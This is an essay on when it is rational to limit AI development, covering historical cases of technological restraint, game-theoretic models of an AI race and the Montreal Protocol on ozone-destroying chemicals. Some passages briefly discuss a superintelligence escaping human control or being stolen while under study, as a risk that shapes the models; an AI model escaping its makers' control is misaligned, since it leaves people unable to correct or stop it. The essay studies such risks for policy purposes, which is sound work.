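# When Is It Rational to Limit AI Development? The Argument and the Cases

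## The question and what a good example must show

A limit on AI development is a decision, rule or agreement under which someone who could build an AI capability builds it later, more slowly or not at all. A capability is something the technology can do, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out AI research, and not the product that contains it. A company can adopt a limit on its own, a government can impose one, and rivals can agree on one. People have argued for at least 25 years about whether any of them could have good reason to do so.

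In the simplest form of the dispute, one side says a certain capability is too dangerous for anyone to build. The other side replies that a rival will build it anyway, so whoever holds back takes a loss and prevents nothing. That expected loss is the competitive pressure on anyone considering a limit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent exchange about limiting AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all mental work) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to China, where the head of Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. It wrote that a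 unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The two sides were partly discussing different proposals, since the Future of Life Institute's call named no country and the reply was about a limit that only the United States would keep.

### Four kinds of limit, three senses of "rational"

A delay postpones development. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and over 30,000 people signed it. A ceiling allows development up to a fixed level. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, proposed an indefinite cap on the computation used to train any one neural network, and another cap on how fast the network may run. A ban prohibits the capability, at least until some condition is met, as in the 2025 statement.

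Withholding from release is different because the maker already has the thing and keeps it from others. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how nuclear physicists around Leo Szilárd withheld knowledge in the 1940s. Some sent papers to journals to establish who had found what, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely so that the results would not help Germany.

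Actual proposals mix these kinds of limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario called Plan A, which combines a ceiling with a five-year delay. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, stop in 2035 once the best models match top human experts, and start again in 2040.

The kind of limit matters when using historical examples, because successful delays are little evidence that bans can work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will build every really advantageous technology whatever anyone decides, but even they grant that humanity may be able to delay one, though not give it up for good.

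A limit is rational if it serves the aims of whoever adopts it, given what they believe and what they expect others to do. This definition has three versions.

A limit may benefit one party whatever the others do. Grace's example is that almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes this kind of case for the US government, arguing that the motive for restraint is the benefit to the United States, not a favour to its adversaries.

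Alternatively, the limit may benefit each party provided the others join, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if a rival is going slowly, the harm a catastrophe would do can be reason enough to go slowly too, even for someone who would rush if the rival rushed.

A limit may instead benefit the parties only as a group. All of them prefer general restraint to a general race, but each would gain by breaking the limit whatever the others did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a limit there needs inspection, penalties or some other outside support.

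The argument that "a rival will build it anyway" has no force against a limit that benefits a party even if no one else adopts it. The argument is nearly decisive in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement. In a stag hunt, it is a prediction about the rival, and Carlsmith warns that such a prediction can help make itself true. Grace adds that if the United States would accept a limit and refuses only because it fears China, then China is in an excellent position to propose one, a point that American discussion tends to skip.

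### Relinquishment and its critics

The modern argument starts with Bill Joy's Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely in their own laboratories. Joy feared that knowledge alone might one day be enough for mass destruction. He thought technical shields would take too long to build and would be about as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment." By this he meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

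Joy found a hopeful precedent in the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, and a discouraging one in the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started that project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. If he was right, competitive pressure is not the only thing that keeps a dangerous project going, so removing the rival may not stop it.

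He also saw that the practical difficulty would be verification, which means checking that another party is keeping a limit. Verification gets harder the more forbidden work looks like legitimate work. Nuclear tests were conspicuous, and instruments could detect their radioactivity. Commercial technologies would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

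The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He called relinquishing technological advance "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and predicted that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop devices able to replicate in a natural environment. By his own account, the two men largely agreed that some technology should be given up and differed over how much.

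The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Grace quotes, took a harder line in 2014. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He gave no date, so the conjecture is compatible with a very long delay.

Barnett and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, go further and claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses. Their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In *Technocalvinism*,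 Drago rejects this determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first.

The paired inventions seem to me weaker evidence than they look. They show that an idea rarely has to wait for one particular genius. But Barnett and colleagues mention nobody who was trying to stop work on aluminium or the telephone, so we cannot learn from these cases what happens when the people able to build something have been warned about it.

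Two essays from 2022 used historical cases to address the question. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, collected cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that many at the time thought inevitable. The cases include radiological "death dust" weapons, weather control, a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In the other essay, Grace (2022) argued that restraint is ordinary and listed valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics appears to have slowed, including human cloning and geoengineering. Several countries held back on cloning without any explicit agreement that Grace knew of. Grace tentatively held that slowing AI is probably worth attempting, but mainly urged people to stop dismissing the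 idea without examining it.

### Five tests

Machines go unbuilt for many reasons, so a long list of unbuilt machines proves little. A past limit that passes five tests is evidence that a limit on AI could work. Each test is easiest to understand through a case that fails or nearly fails it.

- Temptation: the maker stood to gain. Grace imagines a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes. Probably nobody has ever built one, and nobody had to resist building one.
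- Ability: the maker or a rival could have built it. When Kurzweil endorsed the guideline on self-replicating nanomachines, he thought such machines at least a decade away, so obeying it cost nothing.
- Choice: people refused it because of the harm, and not because it failed or cost too much. Nuclear-powered aircraft, which Maas says fell to both risk and cost, pass halfway at best.
- Durability: the limit held under pressure. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s, Barnett and colleagues note, as the software spread over the internet.
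- Net benefit: the limit saved more than it cost. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace puts deaths from the infection at 500,000 a year worldwide, though how many of them a vaccine would have prevented is anyone's guess.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is the nearest precedent for the tests of temptation and choice. It comes from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, and collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. That last condition is too strict for AI. If people could no longer correct or stop a superintelligence, its developer would suffer along with everyone else, so cases in which a technology's makers feared for themselves are also relevant.

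Temptation is hard to establish because a technology may be very valuable to society even if no company or government could capture much of that value. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reviewed geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The sums at stake were enormous, but it was unclear, for instance, whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by having a covid vaccine two months sooner. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

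A limit that fails only on net benefit still shows that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that they can be wrong to do so.

### What the record hides

Maas gives two warnings about reading the history, and both suggest that restraint is more common than it appears. First, people forget technologies that were never built. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, while those abandoned at the design stage are obscure footnotes, if anyone recorded them at all. Second, when a state turns down a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

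Korzekwa observes that blocking the use of a technology also slows its improvement, because builders learn by building. This can lead to the second mistake. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut construction, and in many places they are now uncompetitive. Someone who looked only at today's prices would conclude that nuclear power lost on its merits.

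But the warning can be overused. If every apparent failure might be a disguised refusal, no failure could count against the theory that restraint is common. Telling a failure from a refusal requires evidence from the time about what the decision-makers believed and feared, and Maas concedes that motives are difficult to untangle. In some of his cases, people did think the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, the cause was political instability or bureaucratic infighting. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases".

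The opposite worry is that a list of abandoned projects may consist mostly of things nobody much wanted. Much of Maas's list is open to this objection. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", but it moved the money to more practical computing, and Maas mentions no fear of what the machines might do.

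Barnett and colleagues object to the better-known examples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did much the same job. Human cloning would take at least decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of abstinence proves little. They argue that the real test is a technology that quickly offers something unique. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them.

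The example is awkward for them because most of the programmes Maas counts ended without a bomb. But it supports Maas only in part. His count includes programmes that states merely considered, and a state that gives up on building its own bomb while an ally's arsenal protects it has found a substitute.

Neither side can calculate a success rate from its examples. Maas looked for cases of restraint, Barnett and colleagues looked for cases where it failed, and nobody has a full count of serious attempts to limit a tempting technology. Individual cases can still show that some kind of limit is possible and how it worked, so a few are worth examining closely.

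### Where AI differs

Maas did not think his survey justified much optimism about AI. In a lightly edited version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he added that the survey did not show that restraint on advanced AI is desirable, easy or wise. He expected the history to make people only slightly more hopeful that restraint is feasible.

Maas's reason was that several features that seem to have helped past refusals are weak or missing in AI. Some abandoned technologies needed long, uncertain work before there was anything to sell, whereas AI developers can sell each model as they go. Often a single institution owned the whole line of research and could end it, but frontier AI has several competing developers in more than one country. Maas also thought that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

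The remaining feature on his list, public aversion, has probably changed since 2022. Roussel and colleagues cite Future of Life Institute polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding. Carlsmith adds an advantage that Maas does not discuss: frontier AI depends on huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, and enforcers could control that supply.

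Korzekwa raises two further difficulties. First, an unauthorised nuclear plant is obvious early in its construction, while a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Second, the dangers of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. A single AI system might endanger everyone, in which case limits as effective as those on nuclear power would still not be good enough.

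## When holding back pays, with and without rivals

Suppose that only one developer in the world can build superintelligence. Since it has no race to lose, delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the value of what a disaster would destroy, is greater than the value of the benefits postponed. If waiting a year would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the wait is worthwhile as long as a year of benefits is worth less than 2% of what a disaster would destroy.

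People who accept that comparison still reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagree about whose lives are at stake.

### Future generations and people alive now

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. On his cautious estimate of ten billion people around each star in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The chance of getting there at all still matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million.

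The argument depends on counting people who may never exist as much as people who do. Bostrom saw that dropping this assumption changes the answer. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the deaths from old age that happen during the wait.

Bostrom (2026) put numbers on that trade-off 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everybody. This is true for any x below 97%. He compares launching to risky surgery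 for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

Hardly anyone proposes to wait forever, so the more useful version of the model lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk. Its solution is a stopping rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. If it removes half each year, waiting is more worthwhile and the threshold drops to about 3%. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom calculated.

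| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting for safety research is rarely worthwhile if the research is very slow, and the wait is short if it is very fast. In this model, a delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer, and otherwise it leads to more deaths with no benefit.

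These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same rule with 10% yearly progress would put the threshold at about 6%. A developer starting from a 20% risk would then wait almost eleven years instead of eight months. Discounting can also lengthen the wait. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% yearly progress, the table shows no wait, but Bostrom gets a wait of 29 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before.

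He argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers who have a finished system can test it and use it to help them, so safety should improve very quickly for some weeks or months, then more slowly. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. However, the model puts nearly all the danger at launch and leaves out the risk that the system escapes, or that someone steals it, while its makers are still studying it.

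Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A short moratorium might also become permanent.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that its conclusion follows almost entirely from counting only the life-years of existing people. Existing people also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Another reader complained that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome, when AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is not his overall position, and that he wanted to work out what follows from it. The argument implies that older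 people should want more speed than younger ones, yet Haggstrom, aged 58, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that accelerating AI in present circumstances is abhorrent.

Most governments care somewhat about future generations and much more about the current one, so their aims lie between the two that the papers assume. The papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. When the starting risk is tens of percent and safety research halves the remaining risk each year, even the calculation that counts only people alive now favours waiting two years or more. The papers disagree most when the risk is a few percent and safety research is slow.

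### Waiting in order to learn

People can also use a delay to find out how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns about its risks. In the model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Counterintuitively, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. The reasoning is easier to see when the harm can't be undone, because adopting a technology too early does more damage if the technology keeps becoming more powerful.

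Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questioned the assumption that delay helps regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, delay teaches them little, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if society can reverse the adoption later.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A developer can scale a technology up but never back down. Scaling up reveals something about the dangers, and so does time, because some side effects take years to appear. Going slowly therefore keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Regulation is difficult because the developer may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the rest of society.

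They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the developer may scale up in each period, revises the cap as evidence comes in, and lets the developer go more slowly without penalty. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy, among those with that guarantee, that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

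Which argument applies to AI depends on the capability. Gans's reasoning fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the company can withdraw it and might never have found the fault without users. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody could withdraw it, and a fatal first failure would leave developers no chance to apply what they learned.

### A payoff table for two

Now suppose the developer has an equally capable rival. Let W be the value of winning the race, L the harm from letting the rival win, and D the loss from a disaster. Whoever builds superintelligence causes a disaster with probability p, and the disaster harms both sides. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, nothing changes and both payoffs are zero. The table shows the expected payoff to one side.

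| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Race | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

When the rival holds back, racing pays only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Rearranging this, holding back is the better reply whenever

p > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, the risk of disaster has to exceed 50% for holding back to be rational. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

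If a rival races, however, the chance of disaster is p whether or not the other side joins, and joining gives that side an even chance at the prize. In this table, racing is therefore the better reply to racing unless disaster is certain.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether p is below or above the threshold. If W and L are 1 and D is 9, racing alone at a 5% risk is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5. Each side would therefore break a promise to hold back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, racing alone is worth −1, so neither side wants to be the only one racing, and the game is a stag hunt. Both sides can still get stuck racing, because mutual racing gives each −1.8 and a side that stopped alone would get −2.6.

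The harm from losing, L, does not appear in the threshold. In this model, then, raising L cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although people often defend racing by describing how terrible a world run by the rival would be. A larger L does mean that each side in a stag hunt must be more confident that the other will hold back. With the numbers above and a 20% risk, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises to 62%. It also rises as the risk falls toward the threshold, reaching 81% at a risk of 12% with the original value of L.

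The table assumes that holding back removes the danger completely. Carlsmith gives an example without that assumption. If one country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world that the country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world falls somewhere between the two countries' preferences. Rushing therefore lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points when the rival is also rushing, and it improves the outcome if humanity survives. But if the rival is patient, rushing raises the risk by 40 points.

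How much those 40 points should matter to a country depends on how it rates a world led by the rival. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a world led by one's own country is 1, rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5. If a shared world falls exactly halfway between 1 and the score of a world led by the rival, holding back is worth more than rushing as long as that score is above about 0.11. A government should therefore rush only if it regards the rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction.

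Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think the race defeats its own purpose, because the more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give, the more reason a rival has to attack before it loses, and the worse it would be to lose control of the system. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. This is too strong, because it holds only if p and D are large enough to pass the threshold, and even then two rational states that expect the worst of each other can keep racing.

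By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the game ends in mutual sabotage. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control. Writers who name the game differently therefore agree on much of its logic and differ mainly in how much danger they assume.

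### A leader and a follower

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues modeled two states, one of which may be ahead, that each choose to race or pause. Racing changes both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster. Pausing means taking every precaution, and one state still wins eventually, so a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning.

The model has five quantities:

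- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the follower, which is 0 at parity.
- W, the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. (This is a different W from the one in the table above.)
- C, the cost of a disaster, measured in units of a safe win.
- s, the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a disaster.
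- σ, technological uncertainty.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises the chance of winning at parity from 50% to 82%.

Each state then has two thresholds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both do the same thing. A state prefers to pause when its rival is pausing if

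C > [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

It prefers to pause even when its rival is racing if

C > [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and equal capabilities, Q is 0.5, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second is about 8.9. If the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of the prize, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. If the harm is more than 8.9 times the value of the prize, both pause without needing any assurance about the other, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

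The Trust outcome, a stag hunt, lies between the two thresholds. Suppose the loss from a disaster is three times the value of the prize. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state gets only 0.33, so neither has a reason to cheat. But if both race, each gets about −0.03, and the first to stop would drop to −0.19.

Other assumptions move the thresholds a long way, as the same formulas show for two equally capable states.

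| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both pause unprompted if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |

A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. The parameter σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

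A capability gap produces the fourth outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races. With a gap of 0.3 and the original assumptions, the leader would win 95% of the time if both states raced or both paused. It has so little to gain from racing that it pauses however small the harm from a disaster, even if the follower races. When the leader pauses, the follower has a 5% chance of winning if it pauses too and an 18% chance if it races, an advantage it would lose if the leader also raced. The follower therefore races until the harm from a disaster reaches about 3.9 times the value of the prize, and above that both pause.

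### Why the RAND model is gloomier

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

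The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, this gain is 2. When c is 1, two cautious countries expect 6 each, but either could get 7 by accelerating alone. When c is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5, so mutual caution is stable. Despite the report's title, then, its model is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small compared with the advantage of being first.

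Its predictions are bleaker for cases where trust fails. With c at 3, two accelerating countries get 3 each, and one that slowed down alone would get 1. Raising c to 1,000 would not make slowing down alone the better choice, because the country that did so would still bear all of c. Mutual acceleration is therefore stable in this model however severe the risk, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues a high enough cost makes each state stop on its own.

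The difference comes from one assumption. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country reaches AGI first. Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster, so a careful state prevents one by winning. Neither assumption is obviously right. If a safe superintelligence could stop others from building a dangerous one, the winner's precautions would decide the outcome. If the loser carries on and builds its own, as Roussel and colleagues admit it might, the RAND assumption is closer to the truth.

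A second reckless developer might also add to the danger because, as Carlsmith points out, two rushed projects may fail in different ways. If the added risk is large enough, going slowly becomes the only rational choice for both developers. In the RAND example, this would happen if a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the shared cost.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. If one country breaks an agreement, the other can punish it by accelerating for good. This threat is weaker the more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, so an agreement would be easiest to keep early on. But the threat works only if returns before AGI are higher when both countries are cautious than when both accelerate, which is doubtful when developers can sell each new model. Root found that repetition made competition worse, which is another reason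 not to rely on it to sustain an agreement.

The advantage of being first may be smaller than it is in either model. If a follower can copy a leader's work cheaply, A − B shrinks and there is less reason to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their calculations.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first paper to formalise this kind of race, according to Roussel and colleagues. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger can increase with more teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and with greater enmity between teams.

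They also found that the danger can increase as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is nearly level with a rival can see that cutting a few corners would win the race, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference.

This is compatible with the advice of Abraham and colleagues, who want rivals to share information and verify each other's commitments, because the two findings concern different information. Knowing that a rival is keeping its promise supplies the trust that a stag hunt needs, while learning that the rival is two months behind gives a developer a reason to hurry. An inspector who checks for forbidden training runs would ideally report whether there were any and reveal as little as possible about how good the permitted models are.

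*Racing to the Precipice* also makes restraint harder than necessary by capping the cost of a disaster at the value of the prize. Roussel and colleagues found their Trust and Subversion outcomes only after they removed this cap.

But they kept the number of players at two, reasoning that only two states have enough computing power and talent. Adding players makes a stag hunt more likely to fail, even if all of them want it to succeed. Suppose one racer is enough to cause a disaster, and each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. An agreement that two cautious governments could keep on trust might need inspections and penalties once ten can break it.

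### Disbelief and divided interests

All these results assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose one side puts the risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 1%, with a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. The rival expects racing alone to gain it 0.9 times the value of winning, so it races. The worried side then does better by racing as well. The less worried side therefore determines the outcome for both, even if its estimate is the wrong one. Carlsmith adds that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down, which would make the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

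Roussel and colleagues think beliefs are moving in the right direction. They cite a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and several governments then founded AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that officials had heard the warnings, but weaker evidence about C, which compares the harm from a disaster with the prize for winning, because none of these steps required a government to give up any part of the prize. Estimates of the prize may also have been rising, as the title of the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, suggests.

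A country's leaders make its decisions, and what is rational for a leader may be bad for the country. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration faces an election every four years, which rewards results before the next vote. Bostrom mentions that some people might want to hasten superintelligence for glory, profit or influence.

A leader's own lifespan could matter as well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Suppose a ruler expects to live another ten years and cares only about living longer. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's stopping rule this ruler would launch once the risk fell to about 48%, compared with 19% for an average person with 40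 years left. From a starting risk of 50%, the ruler would wait about four months and the average person more than nine years.

The same conflict arises between a company and the public, since the company's owners collect much of the gain from success while everyone bears the harm from disaster. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this version of the problem because a government can impose one rule on all the companies in its territory, so none of them has to trust the others to hold back. Countries have no government above them, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be wise, given how much power it would hold.

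## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a limit that paid even for one country alone

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternative gases were flammable or toxic. They later used CFCs in air conditioners and, above all, in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Three years earlier, researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

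Before anyone had observed any damage, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential uses. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that the ban cut aerosol production by nearly 95% and cost little. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, and it acted without any international agreement.

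European governments did not follow. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and the chemical company ICI strongly influenced British policy. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. By 1982, American delegates were saying they would not have banned the sprays in 1977 if they had known what they knew now.

In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The "hole" grew to the size of the United States, and negotiations sped up. At Montreal in September 1987, the American side wanted a cut of 95% and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on halving CFCs by 1998 and freezing halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. A panel set up by NASA did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the hole until 1988, after governments had signed.

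### What the limit was worth to the United States

Before the Montreal Protocol, the Reagan administration was divided between its budget office, which resisted deep cuts, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted them. A cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument in favor of cuts. The EPA's estimates, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett, also supported them. These estimates are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

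| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States alone keeps the limit | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 10.4% | 49% |
| All members keep the limit | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent by acting alone. In the payoff table for two rivals, holding back alone was a mistake unless disaster was certain anyway, because a single racer could cause the disaster. Ozone damage instead grew with the total amount of gas released, so each ton the United States did not emit prevented some cancers among Americans, even if other countries emitted as much as before.

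But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. By 2100, emissions from other countries would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing. A treaty was therefore worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, at no extra cost.

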